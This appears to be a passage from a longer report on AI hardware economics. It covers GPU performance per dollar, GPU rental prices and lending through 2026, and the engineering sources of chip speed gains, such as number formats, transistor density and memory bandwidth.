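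Epoch AI's figures for individual chips make it possible to recompute the quarterly averages and the share of spending that went to Nvidia's Blackwell generation:

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Mid-2023 (third quarter) | 0.87 | 0% |
| Mid-2024 (second quarter) | 0.98 | 0% |
| Late 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
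| Mid-2025 (second quarter) | 1.96 | 60% |
| Late 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

The average amount of computing a dollar buys grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. Nearly all of the gain came from buyers switching to newer models. The same chip became only slightly cheaper, with the H100's price falling from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. By the end of 2025 most buyers had switched, and the average rose only 2–3% in the final quarter. Another jump as large as the one after mid-2024 would need another generation of chips.

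This makes 49% a poor forecast for any single year, but it may be a reasonable one for a decade. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its 2016 launch, which also works out to about 49% a year over nine years. The earlier study's figure was 33%, but that study included gaming cards and measured 32-bit speed, so it left out much of the gain from circuits built for shorter numbers. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that progress sped up.

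Google's and Amazon's chips look unusually cheap in the data because Epoch AI priced them at what the two companies paid their manufacturing partners. Neither company was selling the chips, so they had no sale price to use. Nvidia's prices, by contrast, include its large profit margin. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. If Google had sold the TPU v6e at two and a half times its cost, buyers would have got about the same performance per dollar as from a GB300. Developers who rent a TPU v6e from Google's cloud service also pay Google's margin, which the data leave out. Excluding the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 would lower the average performance per dollar for late 2025 by only about 6%, because most spending is on Nvidia chips.

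The prices also cover only the chip or the card it sits on. A working machine needs other processors, memory, networking and a chassis. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI accounts for these parts by dividing the price of a complete eight-GPU server by eight. Using peak speeds is another simplification, because the share of peak speed a machine achieves depends on software and networking.

### How much of the growth is money

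Fivefold yearly growth in training compute combines 1.49-fold growth in performance per dollar with roughly 3.4-fold growth in spending. Logarithms show how much each part contributes:

ln 5 = ln 3.36 + ln 1.49, or 1.61 = 1.21 + 0.40.

Spending therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the growth. Given the uncertainty in both rates, its share ranges from 63%, if compute grows fourfold and performance per dollar 1.66-fold, to 83%, if compute grows sixfold and performance per dollar 1.36-fold.

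The figure of 3.4 is close to the 3.5-fold yearly rise in training costs that Epoch AI reports, but the match is not fully independent evidence, because estimates of training cost also depend on chip prices. The two trends also cover different periods, with the compute trend starting in 2020 and the price series in 2023. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for cheaper chips to be the main cause of the growth in training compute.

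At these rates, a developer whose fixed budget covers 10% of a frontier run this year can pay for about 3% of one next year. This assumes the developer gets the full benefit of cheaper chips, which a renter may not.

### Contract, spot and advertised prices

Chip rental prices vary with the type of contract. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the market by contract length. The leading laboratories dominate contracts of four or five years, often for sites that draw 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s. Smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years. For less than three months, customers rent on demand at a posted hourly price or use cheaper spot capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice.

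Most of the money is spent under contracts with privately negotiated prices. SemiAnalysis estimates these prices by surveying more than 100 providers and customers each month and checking their answers against actual deals. It sells pricing data and helps laboratories find chips, so it has a commercial interest in this market.

Advertised prices are easier to collect, but they respond slowly. A provider typically keeps its on-demand price fixed for long periods, even as the share of its chips in use rises and falls, and changes it only when too many chips are idle or none are left. During a shortage, there may be no chips available to rent at the posted price.

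Advertised prices can be well above what renters actually pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in an index of completed rentals from neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs). The median of 36 advertised on-demand rates was $3.53, or 29% higher. The two figures come from different samples, so the difference is not an exact measure of the discount.

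*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks advertised prices at 75 providers. In early November, the median price of an H100 was $3.92 an hour on demand, or $3.26 for customers who commit to a longer period. For chips in the H100's age group, spot prices were 46% below the same provider's on-demand prices. Prices varied much more between providers. An H200, which has the same processor as an H100 but more memory, cost from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, partly because of differences in networking, service and the rest of the machine.

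### Two years of falling rents, then a reversal

Rents fell for about two years before they rose. SemiAnalysis's composite of H100 spot prices dropped by about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025 (Feeley 2026, *Are the Neoclouds Done?*). A dollar therefore rented about 2.3 times as much time on the same chip, an improvement of roughly 50% a year. Most people in the industry expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived, because those chips do the same work at lower cost.

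SemiAnalysis found that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of almost 40%. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none left.

Rents continued to rise into the autumn. In October, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published data from Ornn, a company that tracks and brokers GPU rentals. Every GPU in the data cost more to rent than in January, including the A100, which came out in 2020 (Sternstein, 2026, *Charts of the Week*).

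News reports of these data disagree on how much rents rose. Asianet Newsable gives increases since January of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 35% for the H100. A Russian report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143%, 111% and 54%, with 9% for the A100. But Sternstein gives 9% to 143% as the range by which current rents exceed what they would be if they had declined in equal steps over a six-year life. On that measure, a chip whose rent had not changed all year would still show a growing gap. The Russian report probably confused the two measures, whereas Asianet Newsable gives them separately. Andreessen Horowitz has a financial connection to the data, because its crypto fund led Ornn's first large investment round, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*.

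Prices have risen much more for some chips than for others, and fairly mildly for the H100. SemiAnalysis explains that the newest large systems are best for running big mixture-of-experts models, while H100s can still be the best value for training. This helps small developers somewhat, because the chips they can train on are not the ones in greatest demand.

Newer chips offer renters little extra value. In Sarı's November data, a B200 costs $7.99 an hour on demand, about twice as much as an H100, and its peak speed on 16-bit numbers is about 2.3 times as high. A renter who switches to B200s therefore gets roughly 13% more arithmetic per dollar at peak speed. By Epoch AI's figures, a buyer who chose a GB200 (the same generation as the B200) over an H100 in 2025 got about 76% more. In a shortage, the owners of new chips can keep most of the benefit.

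Rental prices are therefore a poor basis for extrapolation. If the H100's one-year price had kept falling at the earlier rate, it would have been about $1.10 in October 2026. The index of completed rentals, which is a different measure, was two and a half times that.

### Demand and the memory shortage

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for running models rather than training them. AI agents that write code work through many steps and use far more computing than a chatbot answering a question. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in a single quarter. Image and video generators also added to demand, as did open-weight models, which many companies run on rented chips. Laboratories with fresh investment competed for the same hardware. A small developer looking for chips to train on has to outbid these customers, and SemiAnalysis doesn't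 expect them to hold back much as long as AI tools earn several times what they cost.

Supply was also short, partly because memory chips, which both GPUs and the servers around them need, had become expensive. By early 2026, contract prices for two common types were heading for about four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Some neoclouds postponed or cancelled new clusters because the expected rents no longer justified the investment. Laboratories also kept renewing contracts for their older H100s, which would otherwise have become available to others.

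The memory shortage also affects purchase prices. The New Indian Express reports that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card that sold for about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025, now costs $16,000. A dollar spent on that card buys about half as much performance as it did at launch. Epoch AI's series ends in December 2025, so it doesn't include the 2026 price increases, and one card's price isn't enough to tell how much the average has changed. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects memory to stay scarce through 2027.

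### Who is shielded

Buyers who fixed a price before the rise have some protection. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* (2026). At 730 hours a month, that is $5.27 per GPU-hour. *How Large is the AI Circle?* (Tunguz, 2026) compares this with a spot price of $8.77 for a B200 in October. The comparison exaggerates Anthropic's saving, because the B200 is a recent chip and the contract covers Colossus, whose older chips rent for less. Either side can also end the contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic's protection may not last until 2029.

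Cloud providers that bought chips early can pass some of the savings on to customers. CloudPe, an Indian provider, told The New Indian Express that it had bought much of its stock before the surge and expected GPU rental prices in India to rise only 15–20% over the next 12 to 18 months. Start-ups without contracts or their own chips are the most exposed to rising prices. They struggle to get long contracts because providers can now choose their customers and increasingly want part of the money in advance. SemiAnalysis reports that smaller laboratories have started agreeing to prepay more than 20% on contracts of four years or longer.

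Buying avoids the risk of rising rents if the developer can keep the chips busy. At the 2025 low of $1.70 an hour, rent would have taken 21 months of continuous use to equal the $26,000 price of an H100. At $2.74, it takes 13 months. The break-even point is later in practice because the owner also has to pay for the server, electricity and upkeep. If a developer needed the chips for only two months, they would sit idle for the rest of the year unless it could rent them to others.

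Futures contracts might one day let small developers fix GPU rental prices in advance without signing a long lease. Two large exchanges, CME and ICE, plan to offer them, but regulators had not approved any when Newcomer reported on the plans in autumn 2026. A trustworthy reference price is also only starting to emerge. S&P Global Energy announced daily assessments of American GPU rents in time for December, with separate prices for on-demand and interruptible service.

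### Prices and lending at the end of 2026

Rents for the most expensive chips began to fall between mid-October and mid-November. A Cailian Press story, reposted by SpaceX资讯 (2026) as *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, gives figures from Ornn's index of completed rentals. The B300 was down 24% from its mid-October peak, to $10.87 an hour. The H200 and B200 peaked in November, after which the H200 fell 16% to $6.53 and the B200 fell 8.8% to $9.07. If the B200's rent rose 120% between January and late October, it started the year at about $4 an hour, and the latest price was still more than twice that.

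SpaceX also cut its price for small, short-term Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, close to what large customers such as Anthropic and Google were paying. Small customers had therefore been paying roughly 25–55% more for the same kind of chip. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that New Street Research, an investment research firm, sees the cut as a narrowing of that gap rather than a collapse in prices. SpaceX is also offering about 50,000 H200s for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, 23% below the current price. SemiAnalysis believes that Anthropic will not renew its lease on them, though neither company has confirmed this.

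Lending terms may limit how far rents fall. Neoclouds borrow heavily to buy chips, and in October the chief executive of Nebius, one of the larger ones, said that some sources of debt had temporarily been unavailable. He says in Asianet Newsable's *Nebius CEO Admits Neocloud Financing Has Tightened* that the company is relying partly on advances from customers. Nebius obtained $3.5 billion from Citi that month, but only for 364 days and at an initial interest rate 2.75 percentage points above the benchmark, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nebius Says It Is ‘Sequencing’ Its Financing After Getting $3.5B From Citi*.

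Lenders now care a great deal about who will use the chips. In late November, CoreWeave, another neocloud, was preparing to borrow $4.5 billion for GPUs that Meta had agreed to rent. The Business Times' *CoreWeave's banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week* reports early discussions of an interest rate of 7–7.5%. By comparison, one of CoreWeave's ordinary bonds yielded 18% on 25 November, and some of its bonds had yielded about 15% in October.

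A year's interest on a $26,000 chip bought entirely with borrowed money is $1,820 at 7% and $4,680 at 18%, or 21 cents and 53 cents an hour over 8,760 hours. The difference of about 32 cents is 12% of the H100's October rent. A neocloud that serves start-ups has no customer like Meta to reassure its lenders, so it is more likely to pay the higher rate or not to build at all. In the short run, expensive debt could instead lower rents, because providers under pressure to make repayments may cut prices to keep their chips busy.

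### The bill for a million H100-hours

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. A million H100-hours therefore come to 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two and a half times what Chinchilla took. The bill depends on the date and on the kind of price:

| Kind of price | Date | Price per hour | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | October 2025 | $1.70 | $1.70 million |
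| One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | March 2026 | $2.35 | $2.35 million |
| Completed neocloud rentals (EconoTimes) | October 2026 | $2.74 | $2.74 million |
| Advertised, with commitment (Sarı) | November 2026 | $3.26 | $3.26 million |
| Advertised, on demand (Sarı) | November 2026 | $3.92 | $3.92 million |

Only the two SemiAnalysis prices are directly comparable. The 61% rise from $1.70 million to $2.74 million reflects both a change in the market and a change of index. A small developer may face a larger increase, because few training projects suit a one-year contract, under which a million chip-hours means 114 chips running all year. A team that wants 1,000 chips for six weeks has to use the short-term market, where prices are higher and large clusters are hard to find. Spot capacity could reduce the cost to around $2.1 million if Sarı's average discount applied to H100s, but the team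 would have to save its work often and restart whenever the provider reclaimed the chips.

The change matters most for the largest runs a small actor might attempt. Matching the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama 3.1-405B would take about 26 million H100-hours. At the October 2025 contract price, renting the chips would have cost about $45 million, just within the $50 million limit for a small actor. At the price of completed rentals a year later, it would cost $72 million.

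## Chip engineering: clock speed, density, parallelism and number formats

Rents rise and fall with supply and demand, but over many years a dollar buys more computing mainly because new chips do more arithmetic. A chip's peak speed is the product of three quantities:

peak speed = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × clock speed.

A chip's speed depends on its clock speed, the number of cycles it runs each second, and its parallelism, the number of operations it performs at the same time. Parallelism has contributed far more than clock speed to the growth in AI chips' speed. It depends on transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of chip area, because every extra arithmetic unit needs transistors and chip size is limited.

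### Clock speed across four chips

The K20X, a 2012 GPU, has 2,688 cores and runs at 732 million cycles a second, according to Nvidia's *Tesla K20X GPU Accelerator*. Each core can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the peak speed is 2,688 × 2 × 7.32 × 10⁸, or 3.94 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

The V100, from 2017, added 640 tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. Each performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle, according to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?* The *H100 white paper* lists the V100's clock speed as 1.53 GHz (billion cycles a second). Multiplying 640 cores by 128 operations per cycle and by the clock speed gives 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which matches Nvidia's datasheet.

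The table compares these two chips with the H100 and B200. The H100's clock speed comes from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*. The B200's comes from the comparison site HMC Tech. Chips and Cheese's hands-on review, *Nvidia's B200*, also puts it close to the H100's. The last column gives the logarithm of the clock gain as a share of the logarithm of the total gain.

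| Chip | Clock speed | Peak operations per second, shortest format listed | Total gain over K20X | Gain from clock speed | Clock's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 0.73 GHz | 3.94 × 10¹² (32-bit) | – | – | – |
| V100 (2017) | 1.53 GHz | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ (16-bit) | 32× | 2.1× | 21% |
| H100 (2022) | 1.98 GHz | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit) | 500× | 2.7× | 16% |
| B200 (2024) | about 1.98 GHz | 9 × 10¹⁵ (4-bit) | 2,300× | 2.7× | 13% |

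Clock speed therefore accounts for about an eighth of the gain from the K20X to the B200. Its share rises only to 16% if the B200 uses 16-bit numbers, at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The B200 performs about 1.2 million operations per cycle at 16 bits, compared with 5,376 for the K20X.

### Why clock speeds stalled

Clock speed used to contribute much more to performance gains. The National Research Council's *A History of Computer Performance* (2011) shows that processor speed on standard test programs rose by more than 50% a year until about 2004. Progress then slowed sharply and clock speeds stalled, mainly because faster clocks needed too much power.

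A transistor's gate behaves like a tiny capacitor, which the chip must charge and discharge to switch the transistor on and off. The power this takes follows

switching power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. If every dimension and the voltage fall by a factor of 1.4, capacitance also falls by 1.4 and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. The power it uses changes by

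(1/1.4) × (1/1.4)² × 1.4 ≈ 1/2.

The transistor also takes up half the area, so a square millimetre holds twice as many transistors and gives off the same heat as before. Under Dennard scaling, each new generation of chips could have more transistors and a faster clock without using more power.

The scaling broke down when voltage stopped falling. A transistor needs a certain voltage to switch on, and lowering this threshold lets more current leak through when the transistor is off. Each reduction of about 0.1 volts multiplies the leakage by ten or more. Designers therefore had to keep the threshold, and with it the supply voltage, nearly constant. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else scales as before, each transistor uses the same power as before ((1/1.4) × 1 × 1.4 = 1). Twice as many transistors in the same area then produce twice the heat.

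Transistor counts kept rising, though, and designers used the extra transistors to do more work in parallel. Suppose a chip replaces one arithmetic unit with two, each running at half the clock speed. Slower circuits can work at a lower voltage. If 80% of the original voltage is enough, the two units together do the same amount of arithmetic using 2 × 0.8² × 0.5 = 0.64 of the original power, or about a third less.

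Parallelism works well for AI because training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which takes huge numbers of multiplications that don't depend on one another. A program gains little from a second arithmetic unit if each step needs the result of the previous one.

Power still limits clock speed. SemiAnalysis reports that liquid cooling lets Nvidia's Blackwell chips use more power and reach 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, 11% more than the standard B200's 2.25 × 10¹⁵. Most of the B200's advantage over the H100, however, comes from having more transistors.

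### How density makes parallelism possible

The V100 and B200 allow a fairer comparison than the K20X and B200, because both have tensor cores and both can work on 16-bit numbers. The B200's 16-bit peak is 18 times as high. It has 208 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with the V100's 21.1 billion, but it consists of two separate pieces of silicon, called dies. Each is about the size of the V100's single die and holds nearly five times as many transistors. The gain breaks down as follows:

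| Source of the V100-to-B200 gain | Factor | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| More transistors per die | 4.9× | 55% |
| A second die | 2× | 24% |
| More operations per transistor per cycle | 1.5× | 14% |
| Faster clock | 1.2× | 7% |

The last row uses 1.86 GHz for the B200, the speed at which its tensor cores would reach the stated peak. Rounding and small differences in die size could shift the shares by a few points, but density would remain the largest source and clock speed the smallest.

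In this comparison, the first three rows together make up the gain in parallelism. Density accounts for more than half of that gain, so the two explanations overlap. Extra transistors only make a chip faster if designers use them to build useful arithmetic units and programmers can keep those units busy.

Density has contributed less recently. Nvidia's preliminary specifications for the H100 list 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, which makes it about 50% denser than the previous chip, the A100, with 54.2 billion on 826. The B200 uses an updated version of the H100's manufacturing process, and each of its two dies has only about 30% more transistors than an H100. The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits mostly because it has a second die, as each die is only about 14% faster than an H100.

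### Dally's thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, attributes most of the progress to changes in how chips do arithmetic. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a conference talk, broke down a thousandfold rise in the speed of a single Nvidia GPU over ten years. The trend has become known as Huang's law, after Jensen Huang. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an Nvidia blog post, credits the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* with the name. A thousandfold gain in ten years means doubling every year. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the list to cover 12 years and the B200:

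| Source of gain | Ten years, to the H100 | 12 years, to the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Larger chip area | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× (Dally rounds to 5,000×) |

**Number formats.** The K20X needed 32 bits for each number, while the H100 can use 8. This reduces the work of multiplying by more than a factor of four, because multiplication in hardware resembles long multiplication on paper. Two 32-bit numbers, each split into four 8-bit pieces, take 4 × 4 = 16 small products to multiply, while two 8-bit numbers take only one. In Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), about 15 times the 0.2 picojoules needed for two 8-bit integers.

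**Complex instructions.** Before a GPU does any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers to work on. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so 95% of the energy goes to overhead. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices has the same overhead, but its arithmetic uses 110 picojoules, so the overhead falls to 21% of the total. Doing that much arithmetic with single multiply-and-add instructions would take about 73 instructions and 2,300 picojoules, over 16 times as much energy.

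**Manufacturing process.** Nvidia moved from a 28-nanometre process to a 5-nanometre one over the decade. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and more of them fit on a chip. Process names no longer give the size of any part of the transistor, so the step from 28 to 5 doesn't mean every part became 5.6 times smaller.

**Sparsity.** Since the A100, Nvidia's tensor cores can skip two out of every four parameters if those two are zero. Multiplying four inputs by the parameters 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.4 then takes two multiplications instead of four. To use this, a developer has to set two in every four of the model's parameters to zero, ideally without making the model worse. The technique is mainly for running finished models, and most training runs don't benefit.

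The second column breaks down the nearly fivefold gain in peak performance from the H100 to the B200. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doubled the peak, adding a second die doubled it again, and the manufacturing process contributed another 1.2-fold. According to Dally's list, better instructions added nothing.

Dally has a commercial reason to stress the improvements that Nvidia designs itself, since another company, TSMC, makes the chips. His slides also do not show how he separated the factors. More chip area on a finer process leaves room for more tensor cores, so the choice to credit the resulting speed to process or to instructions is partly arbitrary. His list also omits electrical power, though the K20X draws 235 watts, the H100 700 and the B200 1,000. Dally estimates that energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold over the 12 years, a quarter of the gain in speed.

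His figures are also peak speeds for inference (running a finished model). The B200's 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second requires 4-bit numbers and sparsity. Nvidia's specification for a server with eight B200s implies a slightly lower peak of 1.8 × 10¹⁶ per chip with sparsity, and half that without it. A developer who trains with 16-bit numbers and no sparsity gets at most 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is about 570 times the K20X's speed, far short of 5,000.

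### How short the numbers can get

Very short formats are harder to use in training than in inference, because training changes parameters by tiny amounts. A common 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. If a parameter stored in this format equals 3 and training adds 0.01, the result rounds back to 3. A thousand of these updates would leave it at 3, although they should raise it to 13. Developers therefore usually keep a copy of each parameter in a longer format for the updates and use short numbers only for the multiplications.

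Short formats are more accurate when each small group of numbers has its own scale. The values 0.001, 0.003 and 0.006 would all round to zero in the format above, but a chip can store them as 1, 3 and 6 with a shared multiplier of 0.001. Dally describes such a method for groups of 16 to 64 numbers. He also compares ways of spacing the 4-bit values. With equal steps, the worst rounding error is 33%, because 1.5 has to become 1 or 2. Spacing the values by a constant ratio reduces the worst error to 9%.

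Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) measured how far shorter number formats had raised the peak speeds of chips in use. Compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the same chip, tensor cores were on average 8 times as fast at 16 bits, 13 times at 8 bits and 18 times at 4 bits. The gains were larger on the H100, at 15 times for 16 bits and 30 times for 8 bits, partly because Nvidia designed it around those formats.

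Each shorter format gives a one-time gain, so a trend line that spans several format changes will overestimate growth after those changes stop. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that chip speed at a fixed 16 bits grew by only 36% a year. At that rate, speed would increase 22-fold in ten years, compared with Dally's thousandfold gain.

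Number formats can't get much shorter. A 4-bit format could shrink to 2 bits, which can represent four values, and then to 1 bit, which can represent two. Even if models still worked at those lengths, the saving would probably be smaller than before, because the circuits for adding up results, tracking scales and moving data don't shrink in proportion. Dally credits the step from 8 to 4 bits with only a doubling, though the long-multiplication argument would suggest a fourfold gain.

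### Growth at fixed precision

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* leaves number formats and tensor cores out altogether. It uses the ordinary 32-bit speeds of 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and asks which features of a chip best predict them. The model it settled on is

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size).

The fit can be compared with alternatives using r², the share of the variation in the logarithm of speed that a model accounts for:

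| Features in the model | r² |
|---|---|
| Clock speed | 0.475 |
| Process size | 0.508 |
| Number of cores | 0.936 |
| Cores and clock speed | 0.947 |
| Cores and process size | 0.950 |
| Cores, process size, clock speed and three measures of memory | 0.968 |

In the data, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years. Putting both trends into the equation gives a speed that doubles about every 2.4 years, with about 80% of the growth coming from cores and 20% from process size. This split is not causal, since smaller transistors make room for more cores, and Epoch AI warns against reading the coefficients as causal.

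The regression is also weaker evidence against clock speed than it looks. A GPU's listed 32-bit speed is normally cores × 2 × clock speed, so any model that includes the number of cores will fit well if clock speeds vary much less than core counts. A model with cores and clock speed fits almost as well as one with cores and process size. Since smaller transistors allow faster clocks, the process-size term probably captures some of the effect of clock speed.

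Comparing the K20X with the H100 can reconcile Epoch AI's results with Dally's. On ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H100 reaches 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, 17 times the K20X's speed, because it has 6.3 times as many cores and 2.7 times the clock speed. Tensor cores, 8-bit numbers and sparsity then raise its peak another 59-fold, to about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Multiplying 17 by 59 gives Dally's thousandfold gain.

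So the regression covers only the 17-fold part of the gain, which came mostly from extra cores, while Dally describes the whole gain, which came mostly from specialised arithmetic. Clock speed accounts for 35% of the 17-fold part because the K20X ran unusually slowly by later standards. Developers whose programs can't use tensor cores have therefore benefited more from clock speed than AI developers have, though most of their speed-up still came from extra cores.

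### The forecast plateau

Epoch AI used the same regression to estimate when progress would stop, extending the historical trends in process size and number of cores and setting two limits. The first is the smallest possible transistor size, which it put at no less than about 0.7 nanometres and probably below 3. For comparison, it gives the diameter of a silicon atom as 0.43 nanometres. The second is the smallest number of transistors a core can use, because once transistors stop shrinking, a chip of the same size can hold more cores only if each core uses fewer transistors. The fewest in the data was about 600,000 per core, and GPUs used for AI had at least 2.4 million.

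The model sampled both limits and the growth trends a thousand times. In the median forecast, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. Speed levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores. Nvidia's L40 had reached 9 × 10¹³ by 2023, so the maximum would be about 1.1 to 11 times its speed.

The forecast depends heavily on the assumptions that process names indicate physical size and that transistors will keep shrinking at the historical rate until they reach the limit. It also leaves out chips with several layers of transistors, designs with fewer transistors per core, and entirely different kinds of hardware. Other estimates that Epoch AI cites are more optimistic. According to one from 2021, a further 20- to 100-fold increase in transistor density is probably achievable, depending partly on whether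 manufacturers can stack layers cheaply. In 2020, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra expected that the cost of computing could fall about a millionfold before levelling off, but she also counted gains from specialised designs and cheaper production.

The plateau suggests that one source of growth in computing may slow. Developers could still get more computing by buying more chips, and manufacturers could still put more silicon in each package, but neither would necessarily provide more computing per dollar. Epoch AI makes the same point about larger GPUs.

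### Why memory grows more slowly

A chip can reach its peak speed only if data arrives fast enough. Epoch AI found that the speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity doubled every 4 years and memory bandwidth (the amount of data the chip can move to or from memory each second) doubled every 4.1 years. At those rates, chips become about 20 times as fast in ten years, but their memory capacity and bandwidth each grow less than sixfold, a gap engineers call the memory wall.

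Several physical differences explain the gap. Most of a GPU's memory is on separate chips, so data has to travel between chips, and a processor's edge has room for only so many connections. Each memory cell also stores its bit as charge in a capacitor, and a capacitor that is too small is hard to read reliably. Moving data also takes far more energy than computing with it. In Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 picojoules, while multiplying two such numbers takes 3.7. A small memory next to the arithmetic unit needs only 5 picojoules per read, but it holds only a few kilobytes.

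Shorter formats widen the gap further. Halving the length of each number halves the data to move but shrinks a multiplier to about a quarter of its size, so the number of multipliers that fit on a chip can grow faster than the data supply.

The effect depends on how often the chip reuses each number. A B200 can perform 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits and move 8 × 10¹² bytes a second, so it needs to do about 280 operations for every byte it moves. The K20X, with a bandwidth of 250 gigabytes a second according to Techgage, needed only about 16. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations. If the chip reads each matrix once and writes the result once, it moves 3n² numbers of 2 bytes each, or 6n² bytes. The number of operations per byte is therefore

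2n³ / 6n² = n/3.

The B200 can reach its peak if n is at least about 840. Matrices in large language models are often thousands of numbers wide, so training can keep most of the arithmetic units busy. When generating text for a single user, however, the chip has to read every active parameter for each new token, and it does only two operations with each one. At 16 bits, that is one operation per byte, which limits the B200 to less than 0.4% of its peak speed. Providers therefore serve many users at once, so that the chip uses each parameter it reads in more operations.

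Bandwidth therefore matters less to a developer who mostly trains models than to one who serves them, but memory capacity is a problem for both. Training commonly needs around 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameters, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. A dense model with 405 billion parameters needs about 6.5 terabytes, which would fill 81 H100s or 36 B200s before counting any intermediate results. A small team can't train such a model on one chip, even slowly, unless it moves much of the data to slower storage.

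The gap between speed and memory bandwidth doesn't widen with every new chip. In SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs H100*, the B200 has 2.39 times the H100's bandwidth and 2.27 times its 8-bit speed. Buyers increasingly need to know how chips perform at inference, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* now includes an index that accounts for memory and the connections between chips. By this measure, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold.

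### What Blackwell adds

The machines that print chip patterns can expose only a limited area at a time, which caps the size of a single die. Nvidia's chips had been close to that limit for years. For the B200, Nvidia connected two dies of nearly the maximum size so that they appear to software as a single GPU.

The connection between the B200's two halves seems to work well. The Chips and Cheese review *Nvidia's B200* found only a slightly longer delay than on earlier chips when one half fetched data from the other's cache (fast on-chip memory). Cache bandwidth fell from 21 to 16.8 terabytes a second when data had to cross between the halves, but that is still high. However, this is one review using its own small test programs. The more systematic *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) mainly tested one half at a time and left delays between the halves for future work.

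Manufacturers can add more dies to a package, and AMD's MI300X already has 12, though many of them are much smaller. But a second die takes about as much silicon as the first and needs its own power, so adding dies increases a package's speed more than it lowers the cost of an operation.

Much of the progress in peak speed now depends on 4-bit arithmetic, as Nvidia's later B300 shows. SemiAnalysis' *B300 vs B200* lists the B300 with 1.5 times the B200's 4-bit speed and almost 1.5 times its memory, but the same 8-bit speed and bandwidth, for 20% more power. A developer who trains with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers gets more memory from a B300 but no increase in peak speed.

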